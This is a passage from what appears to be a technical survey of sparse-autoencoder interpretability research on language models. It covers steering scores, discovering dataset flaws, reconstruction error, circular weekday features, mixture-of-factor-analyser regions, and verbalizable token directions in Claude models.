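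One latent in layer 8 is active on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score near zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. "Hair" is a good name for its effect, although its top activating tokens would not have suggested that name.

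On AxBench, using only latents with high output scores raised the steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer of Gemma 2 9B and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another, gains of 86% and 21%. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement because they compare the filtered scores with those Wu and colleagues had reported. LoRA had scored 0.602 and 0.580 in these layers, and prompting about 1.07 in both. Each concept in AxBench belongs to one latent, so removing a latent apparently removes its concept from the test too, and the filtered scores may cover only concepts that are easy to steer.

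In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the latents' names with topic tags, such as "baseball", that users had given to posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums. For each latent and tag, they tested how well the share of a post's tokens on which the latent was active predicted the tag, and kept the 50 best matches per forum. On several forums, steering with these latents scored about as well as LoRA had in the original study. It still scored lower than prompting.

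Better names explain part of this gain. Ratings for whether a response contained the concept came close to those for prompting, unlike with the original descriptions. But the selected latents also steered better than random ones when both kept their original descriptions, so the method also selects latents that are easier to steer with. It can't supply a latent for every concept a user might ask for, since it keeps only the best matches. Dictionaries with more active latents per token steered about as well as very sparse ones.

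The judge adds some uncertainty, since Jørgensen and Hansen found that it gave a concept rating of 0 to several responses that were clearly about the right topic. They regard steering as controlled damage to the model and don't recommend it for products. They see it mainly as a way to check names, because if a latent makes the model write about baseball, its name is unlikely to come from a quirk of one dataset.

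Splitting may also limit steering with single latents. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that picking the latents most correlated with a behaviour was not the best choice across several tasks. Other latents close to the probe's direction steered about as well, and adding these split features helped.

### Finding what nobody had looked for

Detection and steering both start with a known concept. *Position* (2025), a paper on using sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, argues that they are the wrong tests for an unsupervised method. Sparse autoencoders would be better used to find which properties of medical records predict an illness, or which properties of a text bias a model, when nobody has a list of candidates.

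While preparing their data on harmful intent, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. They checked and found that only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe trained on the data could have scored well by detecting questions. They corrected this and other formatting differences before the main comparison, so the linear probes also benefited from what the autoencoder had revealed.

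Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in two datasets. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts, a latent for punctuation separated the classes with an AUC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop. In CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, a latent for ungrammatical text often conflicted with the labels, and in many of those cases the labels were wrong. A vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000. That may overestimate the error rate, since human judges had disagreed with 13% in an earlier check.

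In both cases, ordinary logistic regression could reveal the same flaw. When the researchers ran the punctuation classifier on millions of tokens of other text, it was most active on punctuation. But they used this method to look for the flaws only after the latents had suggested them. Smith and colleagues doubt they would have noticed the missing questions from linear probes alone, though they think other methods could have found their spurious correlations given more time.

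A name doesn't have to be very accurate for this purpose. "Question marks" only had to suggest something to check, and anyone could then confirm it by counting question marks in the data. A latent that missed some question marks because of absorption could have given the same hint. But these discoveries were about datasets, and surprising claims about a model's internal workings are harder to confirm.

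Marks sees more value in a use that falls between discovery and control. A classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies may rely partly on gender. Without data that separate gender from profession, researchers can't train a probe for gender, but they can read the names of the latents the classifier uses and switch off those that seem to be about gender. Marks and his colleagues had some success with this method. Deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well, which he says makes him less confident that the method will succeed on harder problems.

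## What do lists of single directions leave unnamed?

Reading the names of a classifier's latents and switching off those about gender works only if the latents contain everything the classifier uses. Some information about gender could be in the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, or in a pattern across several latents that none of their names describes.

### Splitting the reconstruction error

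Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that some reconstruction error would remain even with an unlimited dictionary. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, looked at what this error contains. They searched for the matrix *B* that best predicts the error from the activation itself:

*x* − *x̂* = *Bx* + remainder

They call *Bx* the linear error and the remainder the nonlinear error.

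Suppose that a legal, a French and a medical source each add to the activation along their own axis of a three-dimensional space, and that the dictionary has no medical latent. The activation (1, 0, 2) then has error (0, 0, 2), and (0, 1, 3) has error (0, 0, 3). A matrix that keeps only the third entry predicts both errors exactly, so all of the error is linear. If the dictionary instead has a medical latent with a threshold of 1, the error is 0.8 when the medical source has strength 0.8 and 0 when it has strength 2. No matrix predicts both of these errors, so some of the error is nonlinear.

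Engels and colleagues tested public autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They left out the first 200 tokens of each text, which should limit the distortion from massive activations at the first token. The linear part of the error accounted for 15% to 72% of its variance, or about half overall. Part of this linear error comes from reconstructions being about 10% too short. If that were the whole explanation, the linear error would point in the same direction as the activation, but their cosine was only about 0.5.

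Engels and colleagues explain the split by supposing that an activation is a sum of sparse features plus a dense part that no small set of directions can capture. The error has three sources: features missing from the dictionary, the dense part, and mistakes the autoencoder introduces. They suggest that the linear error comes mostly from the missing features and the dense part, and the nonlinear error from the mistakes. If so, the linear error contains most of what is still unnamed, while much of the nonlinear error gives little information about the language model.

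They checked this on artificial activations built from an autoencoder's own latents. Noise added to the activations correlated at 0.98 with the estimated dense part, and noise added to the reconstructions correlated at 0.90 with the estimated mistakes. But the method failed on sums of random vectors, even without noise, so the estimates depend on real features being arranged much like the latents.

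### What larger dictionaries still miss

In the middle layers of both Gemma models, larger dictionaries had less linear error, but their nonlinear error stayed about the same when the number of active latents was fixed. In other layers, the nonlinear error fell somewhat. If these trends continue, even a very large dictionary will have both kinds of error in the middle layers.

Larger dictionaries have high error on the same tokens as smaller ones. Multiplying a small dictionary's squared error on each token by a constant predicted a larger dictionary's error well. The errors are therefore predictable enough that a reader could at least find out which texts the named features cover badly.

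The two kinds of error may not be as different as the explanation implies. Engels and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on each, which explained about 46% of the variance in the linear error and 41% in the nonlinear error. The latents from the linear error were about 5 percentage points more interpretable. Both differences are in the expected direction, but we would expect larger ones if the nonlinear error contained almost no features.

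Both kinds of error also affect the model's predictions. Adding either one back to the reconstruction repaired the predictions roughly in proportion to that error's size.

A slower search for the best active latents reduced the total error by 3–5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged, so poor choices of latents don't seem to cause most of the nonlinear error. Errors in the dictionary's directions still could, because the search kept those directions fixed. Engels and colleagues, like Sun and colleagues, suggest giving autoencoders a small dense component alongside the sparse dictionary.

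### The days of the week on a circle

A dictionary can reconstruct activations perfectly and still leave out how its directions relate to each other. Suppose a model stores the days of the week at equal distances around a circle:

| Day | First axis | Second axis |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
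| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

Weekdays are rare in ordinary text, but among weekday tokens both axes are dense, with only one zero in the table. The first axis is hard to name because "close to Monday" fits its top examples but doesn't distinguish Tuesday from Sunday. Together, the two axes have a clear name, "position in the week", and identify the day exactly.

Rotating the axes doesn't help. If the seven days are equally common, the excess kurtosis is −1.5 along every direction in the plane, so neither varimax nor kurtosis-based ICA can single out one pair of axes. The data aren't Gaussian, but the guarantees for both methods also require the two coordinates to be independent, and here they depend on each other.

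A sparse autoencoder would probably learn a latent for each day of the week, because its penalty favours one active latent over two. The names "Monday", "Tuesday" and so on would be accurate, but the list would not show that Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found such circles in real models. They grouped latents with similar decoder directions and rebuilt activations from one group at a time. This revealed circles for days of the week and months in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and for years of the twentieth century in GPT-2.

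The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components of a group. The first component measured intensity, which set the circle's radius, so the whole shape was more like a cone. Someone who named only the first component would miss the order of the days.

### One two-dimensional feature or two features?

Any two directions span a plane, so finding a plane isn't enough to show that a feature is irreducibly two-dimensional. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits it into two parts that are either independent or never active together. The latitude and longitude of place names could be an example of independent parts, and breeds of dog could be an example of parts that are never active together.

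They measure each kind of reducibility separately:

- The separability index is the lowest mutual information between the two coordinates at any rotation. Mutual information measures how much one coordinate reveals about the other, and it is zero if they are independent.
- The mixture index is the largest share of points that lie close to a single line. It is high if one part of the feature is often off while the other is active.

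On the weekday circle, a first coordinate of 0.62 means the day is either Tuesday or Sunday, so the coordinates are strongly dependent. The circle also isn't a mixture, because a line can pass through at most two of the seven points.

Engels and colleagues ranked 1,000 groups of GPT-2 latents by a combination of the two measures, and the groups for days, years and months came 9th, 15th and 28th. This supports the measures, but they had already found these circles by eye. They don't know why they found so few other multi-dimensional features with a clear meaning.

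The definition also allows only rotations and shifts of the coordinates. The legal and French sources are independent, but their directions are 53 degrees apart, so no rotation gives independent coordinates if the sources aren't Gaussian. The separability index could therefore make them look like one two-dimensional feature unless the data are whitened first.

### Does the model use the circle?

Engels and colleagues asked models questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On similar questions about months, Mistral answered 125 of 144 correctly and Llama answered 143. GPT-2 got only 8 weekday questions right, even though its activations also represent the weekdays in a circle, so a clear structure in the activations doesn't show that a model can use it.

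The researchers then edited the activation at the day's token. They fitted a linear map from the activation's five leading principal components to a circle, moved the point on the circle to another day, and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. It usually worked better than replacing only the five components, but that comparison favours the circle because replacing only the components left the rest of the activation in place, where it could interfere.

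The plane they had found from the autoencoder's latents also worked. At layer 8 of Mistral, moving the point in that plane put the new answer's score ahead of the old one's by 2.01 on average, compared with 2.58 for a plane fitted directly to the prompts. When they applied both planes to layer 6, the autoencoder's plane put the new answer ahead by 2.32 and the fitted plane had almost no effect. The autoencoder therefore seems to have found something more stable than the supervised method did, although no single latent described it.

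The model's answer depended on the angle of the point, as we would expect if the plane represents position in the week. "Very early on Monday" also lay closer to Sunday than "very late on Monday" did. Seven separate names would not describe these positions between days.

### Many regions, each with its own axes

If some structure exists only among related tokens, one set of directions for the whole space may be a poor way to describe it. Shafran and colleagues' alternative, a mixture of factor analysers, gives each region of the space its own centre and a few local axes. An activation in region *k* has the same form as in ordinary factor analysis, with a centre added:

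*x* = μₖ + *W*ₖ*z* + ε

where μₖ is the centre and the columns of *W*ₖ are the local axes. The model for the whole space is a weighted sum of Gaussians:

*p*(*x*) = Σₖ πₖ × Gaussian(*x*; mean μₖ, covariance *W*ₖ*W*ₖᵀ + Ψ)

πₖ is the overall share of activations in region *k*, and Ψ is the noise covariance. The model calculates the probability that each region produced a given activation.

Shafran and colleagues trained mixtures with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions on 100 million activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, with ten local axes per region. Some regions cover a broad theme such as film genres, and others a single word such as "National". Broad concepts often span several regions. Of 670 regions, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours.

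In a comparison of the mixture with sparse autoencoders, each method split 50 activations into parts. On average, interpretable parts contributed 0.96 of the total length for the mixture and 0.29 for the autoencoders.

This gap is hard to interpret because the two methods had different tests. An autoencoder latent passed if its published description related to the context, so a wrong description could make a meaningful latent fail. The mixture has only two parts per activation, the centre and the local offset. The offset passed if it placed the activation among others that shared a concept, and no one had to name an axis.

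The researchers also tested how well each method isolates a variable that the model uses. In three tasks the variable is a fact about an entity, and in the fourth it is the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. The supervised method, DAS, uses labelled examples to learn where the variable is.

| Model | Variable | PCA | Autoencoder | Mixture | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
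| Gemma 2 2B | Continent | 70.0% | 71.7% | 85.7% | 84.2% |
| | Language | 56.0% | 58.9% | 64.0% | 69.7% |
| | Country | 53.0% | 56.1% | 60.0% | 67.7% |
| | Answer position | 77.9% | 64.9% | 80.2% | 92.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Continent | 74.0% | 70.6% | 81.6% | 81.1% |
| | Language | 57.0% | 56.8% | 67.3% | 69.1% |
| | Country | 54.0% | 57.6% | 62.8% | 64.1% |
| | Answer position | 74.3% | 65.6% | 70.5% | 91.7% |

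The mixture beat the autoencoder on every task, though it may have benefited from training on the benchmark's training texts. For Gemma, using only the regions' centres hardly changed the results for continent, language and country. But accuracy on answer position fell from 80% to 39%, so some variables depend on the local axes.

The centres are also useful for steering. Moving activations towards a centre roughly doubled the autoencoders' median score on Gemma and improved it by about a third on Llama. Prompting and the supervised method ReFT-r1 still did better.

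### Can the local axes be named?

In the film-genre region, one local axis promotes words such as "fantasy", "tale" and "RPG", and another promotes "sitcom", "television" and "series". These axes could reasonably be named "fantasy" and "television", but rotating the axes within a region doesn't change the fit, so the data would equally support a pair named "fantasy series" and "fantasy versus television".

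Shafran and colleagues acknowledge that the meaningful unit is the whole local subspace, so the labels they gave to the ends of individual axes don't show that the model uses those axes. Applying varimax or ICA within each region might find preferred axes, but only if the activations there depart from the Gaussian distribution their method assumes. Comparing the axes from several training runs would be a simple first check.

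The centres don't have this problem, because rotating the local axes doesn't move them. But they depend on the number of regions, since a finer division can split one theme into several.

### How much can the model itself put into words?

The 2026 Anthropic paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* starts with the tokens in the model's vocabulary and finds a direction for each one, so every direction already has a name. Each direction makes the model more likely to produce its token, now or later in the text. To find it, the researchers average the effects of small changes to an activation over 1,000 prompts. They then rebuild activations from a few of these directions at a time.

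In Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 25 of the directions were typically active at once in the middle layers. Together they never explained more than 10% of the variance beyond what random directions did. Only a small fraction of sparse autoencoder latents aligned with them, and most of the others tracked syntax and other low-level properties.

This small part of the activation strongly affects what the model can report. The researchers asked Claude to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. They split each concept's vector into a part built from the word directions, which held only 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder. When they swapped the first part for another concept's, the new concept entered the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder, scaled to the same size.

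Researchers may be able to name more than the 10% figure suggests. When Claude had to continue a sentence that called for an adjective, it produced one, but the word "adjective" didn't appear among the active directions. The word did appear when the question asked for the part of speech. "The next word is an adjective" would be an accurate name for something the model was using in both cases. Variance is also a poor measure of information. In many models, the first principal component dominates the variance but carries much less information than its share of the variance suggests.

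Phrases capture more than single words. An extension of the method describes each activation with a short list of phrases. In Claude Haiku 4.5, it explained 31% of the variance after whitening, though this figure isn't directly comparable with the 10%.

Even a readable list omits the relations between its words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a list can show that "spider", "legs" and "eight" are all active, but not how the model connects them. Some lists also made no sense to the researchers, who don't know whether these contain noise, concepts without a one-word name, or something they failed to recognise.
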